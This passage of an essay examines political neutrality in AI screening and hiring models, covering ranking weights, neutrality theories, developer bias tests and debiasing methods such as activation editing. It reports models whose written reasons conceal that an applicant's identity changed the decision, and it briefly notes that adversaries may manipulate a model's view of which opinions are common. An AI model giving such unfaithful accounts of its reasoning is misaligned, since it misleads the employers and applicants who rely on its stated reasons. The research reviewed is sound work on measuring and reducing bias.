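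Showing several rankings helps readers who disagree, because each can find the one that matches their priorities. For the antisemitism request, a chatbot could rank by policy towards Israel, by public statements and by recorded incidents. It would still have to choose which rankings to include, since five presidents can be ranked in 120 ways. Many readers will look only at the top list. The chatbot could vary which list comes first, but a user who wanted one quick answer would be worse off.

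A random tie-break keeps an option from losing just because it came second in the prompt. It suits options that are equal on every criterion. Governors A and B are not equal, since people who care most about jobs have a good reason to prefer A. Choosing between them at random would be impartial but would ignore what the user cares about.

When a model ranks by a stated external measure, anyone can check the result. Asked to name the worst president ever, Grok cited Trump's 2024 score of 10.92 out of 100 from the Presidential Greatness Project, a survey of scholars, Al-Sibai reports in Futurism. But the scholars then decide how much each consideration counts, so people who distrust academics' politics will distrust the ranking. Using a source for facts alone is less contentious. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 Californian and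 Texan voters, in which users of an AI guide built on Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data rated it accurate and unbiased. These ratings show that users trusted the guide, but people can also trust a slanted one.

When a voter asks a model to recommend a candidate, the best response is usually to describe how the candidates differ and ask what matters most to the voter. The voter loses little without a recommendation, because the final choice was theirs anyway.

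### The best five applicants

Employers use evaluator models to avoid comparing every applicant themselves. Suppose a housing charity has 80 applicants to run its regional office and tells a model to pick "the best five" for interview, without saying what makes an applicant good. Four are strong on everything and make the list under any sensible weighting. The fifth place is between a former army logistics officer, who scores 9 on running operations and 4 on winning people's cooperation, and a community organiser, who scores 6 and 8.

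The scores are the same as the governors', so the officer gets the interview if operations carry more than 57 percent of the weight. Many Americans associate military service with the right and community organising with the left. The weight may therefore have a political effect even if the model does not favour either party. A paired test that changed only a party label would not detect this effect.

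The charity can settle the matter by stating its weights. If the manager's main job is to keep 200 flats in repair, it might give operations 65 percent of the weight, and the officer wins by about 7.3 to 6.7. If the main job is to persuade private landlords to accept the charity's tenants, it might give operations 35 percent, and the organiser wins by about 7.3 to 5.8. In both cases the charity can explain the result to the person who lost. It should fix the weights before it opens the applications, because anyone who has seen the scores can choose weights that produce the winner they want.

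Weights alone won't settle every comparison. One applicant may have run a church food bank with 40 volunteers, and another may have spent five years as a union representative, handling colleagues' complaints against management. If the criterion is "leadership", the model has to score each role for leadership before applying any weight, and its associations with churches and unions could affect both scores. A more exact criterion, such as "has supervised at least ten people for a year", reduces that influence. But it favours the church applicant, because the union representative represented colleagues rather than supervising them. Replacing it with "has resolved disputes between staff and managers" would favour the other applicant. The charity has to work out which of these the manager will do.

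The other responses are less useful to an employer than to a voter. If the model refuses to choose, a recruiter will choose instead, and the callback experiments suggest that recruiters have political preferences too. Few jobs have an external measure that everyone accepts, though a licensing exam or a trial task can be used for part of the decision. A lottery is reasonable when two applicants are equal on the stated criteria.

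Providing several orderings can help if the model reports what they have in common. It could tell the charity that four applicants appear on every list and that the fifth place depends on whether operations gets more than 57 percent of the weight. The charity then only has to decide on that weighting and doesn't have to reread 80 applications. It could also interview both the officer and the organiser, but it has only one job to offer and may still have to choose between them afterwards.

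## The argument that political neutrality is impossible

The housing charity can fix its weights in advance, but people with other politics could reasonably have chosen different ones. Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from disagreements like this. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. They were writing mainly about what models say, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

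1. People judge neutrality subjectively, so an answer that looks neutral from one political position looks biased from another.
2. Every response to a political topic takes some position, even if the response is moderate or the model stays silent.
3. Training data, algorithms and users all bring bias into AI systems.
4. True neutrality is therefore impossible, in theory and in practice.
5. It would not always be desirable anyway.

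"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that developers cannot achieve true neutrality and should try to approximate it instead. Several of the premises of this argument are weaker when a model is choosing a bookkeeper than when it is discussing abortion.

### Subjective judgements

People disagree about which standard a hiring model should meet, such as identical treatment or group correction. But if two auditors from different parties both accept identical treatment, agree on which cues to test, and submit the same résumés, they will count the same number of changed decisions. Subjectivity affects the choice of standard and cues much more than the count.

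The argument that neutrality is impossible affects tests of conversation more than tests of hiring decisions. Two people counting rejection letters should always agree on the number, but in a test of conversation someone has to judge whether each answer is balanced. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), human graders who assessed pairs of answers agreed only 85 percent of the time.

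Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully evaluate neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can be sure of a decision-maker's intentions. The second problem affects any rule that depends on intent, such as the neutrality principle in memorandum M-26-04. A paired test avoids both problems because it examines the decision, although it can't show what the developer intended or how the decision will affect either party years later.

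### No neutral point

Moderate views are political too, so a chatbot doesn't become neutral by answering halfway between left and right. This is a good argument about answers, but a weak one against equal treatment in hiring. A model choosing a bookkeeper only has to make the same decision whichever party the applicant supports, and hiring a centrist is no more neutral than hiring a Republican. The argument applies again when people dispute the criteria themselves, such as how much each factor in a ranking should count.

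The claim that inaction favours the stronger side applies better to hiring. A model that refuses to rank applicants leaves the choice to a recruiter who may prefer one party. A model that ignores party can also preserve an advantage that one side already has. For example, if a museum gives extra credit for a reference from someone in the field, Democrats will benefit even when the model ignores party, because more of them know museum staff.

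Fisher and colleagues also call neutrality paradoxical, because being neutral means endorsing values such as tolerance and civility, and so not being neutral about them. Equal treatment likewise rests on the belief that people should be able to support a party without losing work, and someone who considers the other party dangerous may reject that. But Fisher and colleagues accept that specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them. This matters for hiring because an employer needs only a standard that it can state, defend and apply to everybody, even if that standard reflects some values.

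### Biased data and random answers

Developers train language models on human-written text and human ratings, and both contain political bias. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same research, adds that developers make many design decisions, each of which can introduce more bias. In hiring, the employer's instructions are another source of bias.

All this makes bias likely, but it doesn't show that bias affects every decision. A model can learn to associate conservatives with some unflattering trait and never use that association when scoring payroll experience. In the 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues, Bard treated Democrats and Republicans almost identically even when it was told the applicant's party. Fisher and colleagues themselves describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than impossibility.

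They also point out that a model's randomness can make it biased in a particular case even if it is neutral on average. This seems worse in hiring, because an applicant, unlike a chatbot user, usually can't try again. But a random rejection is political only if the applicant's party affected her chances, and an auditor can check that by running the model repeatedly.

### Whether neutrality is desirable

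The paper gives reasons for and against neutrality. Neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits subjects on which reasonable people disagree. But many users prefer a model whose answers match their views, companies have free-speech rights, and a model that presents every viewpoint may overwhelm the reader. A model that always balances its answers may also have to use worse sources for one side.

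Most of the objections are weaker for hiring. A partisan chatbot mostly affects the user who enjoys it, but much of the harm from a partisan screening model falls on applicants rather than the employer. Companies have considerable freedom to publish opinions, but employment law already limits whom they may reject. Equal treatment never requires an employer to accept a weaker applicant for balance, though requiring equal selection rates sometimes would. The objection from preference still applies to political organisations, which have good reason to want a campaign manager who shares their politics.

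### Neutrality as a matter of degree

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz works with an account on which someone is neutral between people with conflicting aims by helping or hindering them equally. Fisher and colleagues take from him the point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They therefore think neutrality is worth approximating, even though they believe nobody can fully achieve it.

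In hiring, departures from neutrality can be measured by how much an applicant's chance of an interview changes when her party changes. A model that changes it by 2 percentage points is closer to neutrality than one that changes it by 20. Even if no model ever reaches zero, the difference between 2 and 20 points could decide whether many people get interviews.

Raz also distinguishes narrow neutrality, which covers only what the two sides want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that bears on the conflict. A firm that supplied campaign software to both parties on the same terms would be neutral in the narrow sense. People want accounting jobs for reasons unrelated to elections, so a rule against penalising accountants for the party they support is a form of comprehensive neutrality. This kind is more demanding for employers, and they need a reason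 to accept it, such as the value of letting people take part in politics without risking their livelihood.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to the "ecosystem" of all the models in use. Most change their meaning when the output is a choice between applicants:

| Approximation | In conversation | In hiring |
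|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | A recruiter has to choose instead |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | It describes the applicants without ranking them |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | It cannot give one job to several people |
| Output transparency | It labels a one-sided answer | It reports that a political detail affected a score |
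| Uniform neutrality | It answers consistently whoever asks | It gives the same score whatever the applicant's party |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's views | It adopts the employer's politics at the applicant's expense |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The developer publishes score gaps between party cues |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Employers use different models |

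Reasonable pluralism works well in conversation. In the researchers' tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of political-opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgement only about three-quarters of the time in a small check. Still, a model can clearly give both sides of an argument when its developer wants it to.

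A reader can consider two opposing arguments and keep something from each, but a recruiter with one vacancy has to choose one applicant. A recruiter with five interview slots could include people from both parties, but reserving slots by party would mean selecting people for their politics. An employer with 100 vacancies could alternate between the parties and look balanced overall, but would be treating individual applicants unequally.

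Uniform neutrality carries over almost unchanged. In the paper's notation, a model *M* should respond to an input *x* in nearly the same way with one set of background information, *K*, as with another, *L*:

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*).

If *K* and *L* are Democratic and Republican cues on a résumé, the formula describes equal treatment with a small tolerance. In conversation, *K* and *L* usually describe the person asking, who in hiring is the employer. So another test is whether a model ranks applicants differently for a seemingly conservative company than for a seemingly progressive one when the job and criteria are the same.

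Reflective neutrality is a poor fit for hiring because applicants haven't chosen the employer's outlook, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to share their outlook has chosen it for themselves. Here, this approximation amounts to deference and has all the same problems.

Disclosure works better for hiring. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings by type, with their likely sources and separate versions for different countries and languages. A hiring label could give the average score gap between applicants with different party cues for each kind of job. Fisher and colleagues warn that disclosure doesn't remove bias, and that people who know about a model's leaning can still be influenced by it. The label is also more useful to employers, who can switch to another model, than to applicants, who can only apply elsewhere. A disclosure attached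 to a single score is less reliable than a label because it depends on the model correctly identifying its own reasons.

A variety of models carries over too, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose an applicant applies to four employers and would have a 40 percent chance of an interview at each from an unbiased model. One biased model cuts this to 20 percent because of her party, and another raises it to 60 percent. If the decisions are independent, her chances of at least one interview are as follows:

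| Models the employers use | Her chance | Chance for an equal applicant from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Four unbiased | 87% | 87% |
| Two biased each way | 90% | 90% |
| Four biased against her party | 59% | 97% |

The mixed market treats the parties equally overall, even though every employer discriminates. That is much better than every employer using the same biased model, but it doesn't help someone who applies for a particular job where the model is biased against their party. The mixed market also requires models with opposite leanings, and Fisher and colleagues say most current models have a liberal bias.

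### Approval from both sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a way to use people's subjective judgements instead of treating them as an obstacle. On a controversial question, he wants a model to give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval. Write *a*(*y*) and *b*(*y*) for the shares of sides A and B who approve of an answer *y*. The model should choose the *y* that makes *a*(*y*) as large as possible while

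*a*(*y*) = *b*(*y*).

Suppose 80 percent of side A and 25 percent of side B approve of one answer, 55 percent of each approve of another, and 20 percent of each approve of a third. The model should give the answer with 55 percent approval. Requiring exactly equal approval can produce odd results, because an answer with 60 and 59 percent approval would lose to one with 20 and 20. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which avoids this problem if it means maximising the lower of the two figures.

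Survey participants judge whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want, so they can approve of an answer they disagree with. Approval may still be low on bitterly disputed subjects. Stray suggests that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side because of the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that partisans see even careful, balanced news coverage as biased against them.

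The sides depend on the issue. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and he thinks a survey can handle perhaps three to five groups. Each group counts equally regardless of its size. Someone still has to decide which groups are significant, and Stray considers this perhaps the hardest part. An adversary could also try to persuade a model that a fringe view is widely held.

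His definition has to change to apply to hiring, since no shortlist "includes the perspective" of the people it leaves out. The two sides can instead judge the procedure, meaning the criteria, the weights, the information the model sees, the rule for ties and the route for appeals. The survey question becomes whether the procedure gives everyone a fair chance, including applicants who share the respondent's politics. Among the procedures that find good staff and that equal shares of each side accept, the employer should choose the one with the highest acceptance.

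Suppose a city is hiring housing inspectors and asks residents from both parties which of three procedures they would accept. 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans would accept a score for "community values", 35 percent of each party would accept a lottery among all applicants, and 65 percent of each would accept a published checklist of inspection skills with human review of rejections. The city can choose the checklist because it has the broadest support across both parties, even if residents disagree about what neutrality is.

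Stray defends political neutrality on the ground that people deserve equal respect, even when their opinions don't. This argument seems at least as persuasive when a model makes hiring decisions as when it answers questions. Stray also doubts that offering a variety of products is enough. No designer can determine the right moral stance for every issue and country, he argues, so the default has to be fair. The default settings of hiring software have to be fair for the same reason.

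### What Americans of both parties see

Whether partisans can judge neutrality is partly an empirical question. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to assess answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that many models can take a more neutral stance when prompted and that more users trust the result.

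The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't prove that the answers were slanted, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Its most useful finding for Stray's proposal is that Democrats recognised a slant towards their own side. If people only ever complained about bias against themselves, equal approval would be a poor test of neutrality.

A slant is easier to notice in a paragraph than in a hiring system, because an applicant sees only a rejection and the public sees only who got the job. People may therefore judge the procedure by who was hired. In Iyengar and Westwood's scholarship experiment, partisans backed their own side's candidate, and many of those who did would probably accept a procedure that produced the same result.

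People can also mistake a fair procedure for a biased one. If 90 percent of a museum's applicants are Democrats, an unbiased model will probably produce a mostly Democratic shortlist, and a Republican who sees only the shortlist may reasonably be suspicious. People are just as likely to accept an unfair procedure. Democrats and Republicans might both accept a model that scores "judgement" because the word sounds harmless, even if the model consistently gives one party's supporters lower scores. They might also agree on a rule that excludes supporters of a small third party, whom nobody surveyed.

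Asking people whether they accept a procedure before they know the results removes some of the outcome's effect on their answers. A researcher could also measure that effect by describing one procedure to everybody and randomly varying the winner's party. If 75 percent accept the procedure when their side wins and 45 percent when it loses, 30 points of the approval depend on who won. Approval shows only that people find a procedure legitimate, so researchers still need a paired test to find out whether the model follows it.

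### What developers test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, grades the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

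- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, which fits Raz's point about degrees of neutrality. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to this test but gives no newer score.

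Anthropic tests even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for a persuasive essay in favor of each party's health-care policy. A model scores well if its two responses are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. The grader separately records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

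Newer Claude models do better on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model improved most on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 had more often made a fuller case for one side or added caveats to only one. On Anthropic's consumer site, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8 percent of responses, up from 59.5 percent. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

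A small outside test supports the high scores. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that two graders from other companies judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 of the 36 mirrored pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. On a set of 24 yes-or-no questions, however, Haiku declined to answer 7 and Sonnet 6. A chatbot can stay even-handed by declining both versions of a question, but a model used to evaluate applicants has to assess them.

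Neither company's test includes a decision about a person. Suppose a model rates two applicants who are identical except that they volunteered for different parties' campaigns, and it gives one an 8 and the other a 6. OpenAI's grader would find no political opinion, charged language or missing viewpoint in the 6. The same model could score 100 percent on Anthropic's test by writing equally good cover letters for both applicants. It could also acknowledge the other side by noting that the applicant with the 6 showed leadership on her campaign, but she would still miss a cut-off of 7.

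OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias has the same limit. OpenAI applied the text test to real conversations, and that test would probably miss a biased score for a payroll clerk. The software used in hiring also often differs from the software tested. Anthropic's 2025 test ran Claude with the consumer site's instructions, including those on political balance, but businesses that build on the model can write their own instructions and don't have to follow the same standards.

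A model's political choices may differ widely from its answers to political questions. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's 2025 test, but in the forced vote on the midterm races a year later, Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly picked Republicans when it agreed to choose. These were different versions, and the later one had web search, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is still a good reason not to treat an even-handedness score as evidence of how a model shortlists job candidates.

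### The same model in another language

Both companies' main tests are in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted the passages into numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for the position from those against it. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides, and called this the neutral point.

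This design compares each model with its own account of the two sides in the same language, so the researchers didn't have to define left, right or centre. It shows whether a model's neutral position stays the same, but not whether that position is correct.

The models' political lean varied with the language used. Differences between individual prompts accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Of the remaining 12 percent, terms involving language explained 62 percent, topic explained 26 percent, and terms involving the choice of model explained 12 percent. There was almost no fixed lean for each language, because two languages that diverged on one topic could agree or swap places on another, so a developer can't correct the problem by adjusting every Spanish answer by the same amount.

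The pattern was similar across companies. The average of ten models' results by language and topic predicted the eleventh model's with a correlation of 0.61. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the translations may explain some of this similarity. As a partial check, the researchers swapped near-synonyms within one language, which moved the neutral point by 0.16 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.28 units, and changing the model moved it by 0.09.

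Amayuelas and colleagues also graded 12,318 pairs of opposed passages with a method like Anthropic's, and found 14.5 percent uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were even-handed. Uneven pairs favoured the supporting side, such as the case for environmental policies, 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The overall rate depends heavily on which model does the grading. Two other grading models rated fewer pairs uneven, but the problem topics and the direction were the same. This shared leaning weakens the case for relying on a variety of models, because employers that switch from one company's model to another's may keep much the same leaning.

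Nobody seems to have tested whether a hiring model's treatment of party cues also changes with the language. A hotel group in Miami that screens applications in English and Spanish would have reason to check. It should compare the party gap within each language, not just average scores across languages, because the Spanish applicants may have different experience and a translation can make a good résumé read badly. If otherwise identical Democratic and Republican versions of a résumé score 7.4 and 7.2 in English but 6.9 and 6.1 in Spanish, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8, and an audit in English alone would miss the larger gap.

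## Methods for making a model's decisions more neutral

An employer whose audit finds that a model favors applicants from one party can try several methods to correct this. The simplest is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most invasive is to change the model's internal activations as it processes text. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of race and gender bias, so their effect on political bias must partly be inferred.

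### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest method is to tell the model to ignore politics, which serves the goal of equal treatment. Earlier studies found that similar instructions nearly eliminated race and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks tested whether those instructions still worked in prompts closer to real hiring.

In one study, researchers changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal trouble and forbade favouring or penalising disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring over three paragraphs.

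With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between races stayed below about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap disappeared when the commercial models gave brief reasons before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. The largest gaps averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached up to 15 points for a single instruction.

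All the gaps favoured Black applicants and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. The gaps may have grown partly because models accepted fewer applicants with the realistic prompt. Four models accepted 86 to 95 percent of applicants with the simple prompt but only 40 to 83 percent with the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline cases, and those are the cases in which a name can change the decision. This would not explain why all the gaps favoured the same groups.

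Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's identity did. In one case, its stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her military IT skills were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical, and one of its stated reasons was that his experience was mostly in government and the military. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

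All four instructions also told the models to disregard political orientation, but Karvonen and Marks measured only racial and gender bias, so their study can't show whether the instructions reduce political bias. Their results still give a reason to doubt it, because developers have worked on racial and gender bias for much longer. An employer loses nothing by including such an instruction, but including it doesn't prove that the model complies.

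### Removing the cue

Redaction removes political details before the model sees them. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, tested the same method on gender and ethnicity. He had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, mortgages, university places and other benefits. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time. The models chose women in 56.4 percent of the 23,983 decisions. When Rozado deleted the line that stated each person's gender but kept the names, they chose women in 54.1 percent, so redaction removed only about a third of women's advantage over an even split.

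Deleting the line worked better for ethnicity. The models had chosen White candidates very slightly less often than others, and this difference disappeared once Rozado deleted the ethnicity line, even though the names remained.

Deleting party names from résumés has a similar weakness, because models can often infer an applicant's background from what remains and can act on it. Karvonen and Marks added one line about an alumni network to résumés without names, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly White university such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

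Rozado recommends hiding from the model any details that reveal an applicant's group, while also tracking results by group. For politics, an auditor then needs the political details that the employer hid from the model, which brings back the legal problems of recording applicants' politics. Testing the model with invented applicants avoids these problems. A milder form of redaction is to give the model a summary limited to job facts, which reduced the gaps between applicants from different parties in the experiment by Veldanda and colleagues.

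### Leaving the model less to decide

An employer can also set a scoring rule before anyone reads the applications. For a payroll clerk, the rule might give up to four points for years of payroll work, three for experience with the company's software and three for handling tax filings. The model quotes the relevant line from each application, and an ordinary program awards the points and adds them up.

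Deciding in advance how much military experience should count would have helped Todd Baker. Because nobody had done so, the model could treat the same experience as a strength in one application and a weakness in the other. Mao and colleagues designed a milder version of this method to counter the preference for applicants who trust AI. Their prompts tell the model to base each score on job-relevant evidence instead of an overall impression.

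A fixed scoring rule helps treat applicants equally and keeps the decision to job-relevant facts. People concerned with group results can also see which criterion produces a gap. Some judgement usually remains, but the rule limits its effect. If "communication" carries 20 percent of the weight and political bias lowers that score by 2 points out of 10, the total falls by 0.4 points. The same bias in a single overall score would lower it by the full 2 points.

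The employer should usually score applicants one at a time, because models tend to favour whoever comes first in a comparison. If it needs direct comparisons, Rozado recommends averaging repeated evaluations with the applicants in random order. This can be expensive, because comparing every possible pair of 80 applicants in both orders takes 6,320 requests, while scoring them separately takes 80. Neither approach removes a political preference. For example, a model that prefers the Democrat in both orders will still prefer the Democrat after averaging.

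### Training on paired examples

A developer, or an employer with a model it can retrain, could teach it to give both versions of an application the same score. Let *s*(*x*, D) and *s*(*x*, R) be the model's scores for the two versions, and *h*(*x*) the score that careful human assessors gave the application without its political cue. Training would then try to make this total small:

(*s*(*x*, D) − *h*(*x*))² + (*s*(*x*, R) − *h*(*x*))² + *λ*(*s*(*x*, D) − *s*(*x*, R))².

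The last term penalises any difference between the parties, and *λ* sets how heavily. Without the other terms, a model could avoid this penalty by giving every applicant a 7. If the assessors' scores already favour people with certain careers, the model will learn that preference too.

The method directly promotes equal treatment, but the model may learn to ignore only the cues in its training examples. A model trained on a thousand mentions of the College Republicans could still mark down a volunteer for a gun-rights group. Training a model on one political topic can also unintentionally shift its stance on others, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. An employer that retrains a model should therefore test it on cues, jobs and tasks that were not in the training examples.

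### Editing the model's activations

Activation editing tries to stop a model from using a characteristic at all, rather than instructing it to disregard a characteristic it has recognised. As the model reads, each layer represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction.

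Karvonen and Marks edited the activations as follows:

1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and White people, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread so that a few large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, *u*.
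3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The product *v*·*u* measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Suppose one group averages 8 and the other 2, so the midpoint is 5. Activations at 7.5 and 2.5 both move to 5, and nothing changes in any other direction. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every fragment of text. They had first tried setting the value to 0, which in this example is below both groups' averages, but that left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

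The editing reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the alumni network was the only clue to race, even though the researchers had found the race direction using explicit labels and names in separate texts. This suggests that the direction captured something more general than a list of names.

The costs varied. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its acceptance rates, before and after editing:

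| Model | MMLU | Acceptance, simple prompt | Acceptance, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under the realistic prompt mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising a disadvantaged group to the level of a favoured group of equal size increases the overall rate by half the gap, so even 12-point gaps for both race and gender would account for only 12 points. The editing probably also made that model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset its cut-off.

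Editing can help a model treat groups equally, but it does not address a job criterion that one group meets less often. It also requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could edit the four models in the table because the developers publish them for anyone to run, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can edit their own commercial models. An employer that uses one of those commercial models would have to ask its developer for an edited version.

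### Whether editing could work for politics

Models represent politics internally. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three small models write statements as if they were each of 552 American politicians, then trained simple formulas to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale from the model's activations. The best predictions correlated at about 0.85 with the politicians' actual scores, which come from their voting records. The formulas also predicted the slant of news outlets, and shifting the activations made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

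Karvonen and Marks's method, which worked for race, may miss much of the political information in a model's representations because it starts from a difference in averages. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tested directions in Llama 3.1 8B's representations of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She measured how often each direction would rank a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, where guessing would score 0.5. The difference between the two parties' averages scored 0.715, while a direction found by training a classifier scored 0.945. Karvonen and Marks's rescaling might narrow that gap, but a trained direction looks like a better starting point for politics. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) uses one to reduce political bias in two other small models.

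Removing even the better direction did not make Llama neutral. When Tam set it to zero and had the model complete sentences about policy, the model gave a balanced answer on the minimum wage, but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and gave a left-leaning answer on repealing Obamacare. She edited only one of the model's 32 layers, so later layers may have rebuilt the signal. The model may also represent politics along several directions. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right axis can mix up different political concepts.

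The political direction can also affect answers to ordinary questions. When Tam asked the model where to move in the United States, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after she pushed it left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa after she pushed it right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. The direction might therefore affect how a screening model judges "cultural fit" but not how it counts years of payroll experience.

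A direction that controls what a model writes may have little effect on its decisions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested a direction learned from politicians' statements on other tasks. It strongly affected how models labelled political statements but had only limited effects on simulated votes. The effect on labelling could also reverse between models. Pushing Llama 2 to the left made it label more statements as conservative, while the same push at some settings made Llama 3.1 label more of them as liberal. Developers therefore can't assume that an edit that makes a model's essays more balanced will do the same for its hiring shortlists.

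Evidence from models that give scores is more encouraging. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) studied models that grade answers from 1 to 10. Irrelevant notes changed the grades. For example, attributing the same answer to a disfavoured source, such as "an extremist", lowered its grade. The researchers compared activations with and without such notes, in cases where the grade had clearly changed, to find the direction in which the notes shifted the activations. Subtracting this direction brought grades almost back to normal, while shifts of the same size in random directions had far less effect. Each kind of bias had its own direction, so correcting one did not fully correct another.

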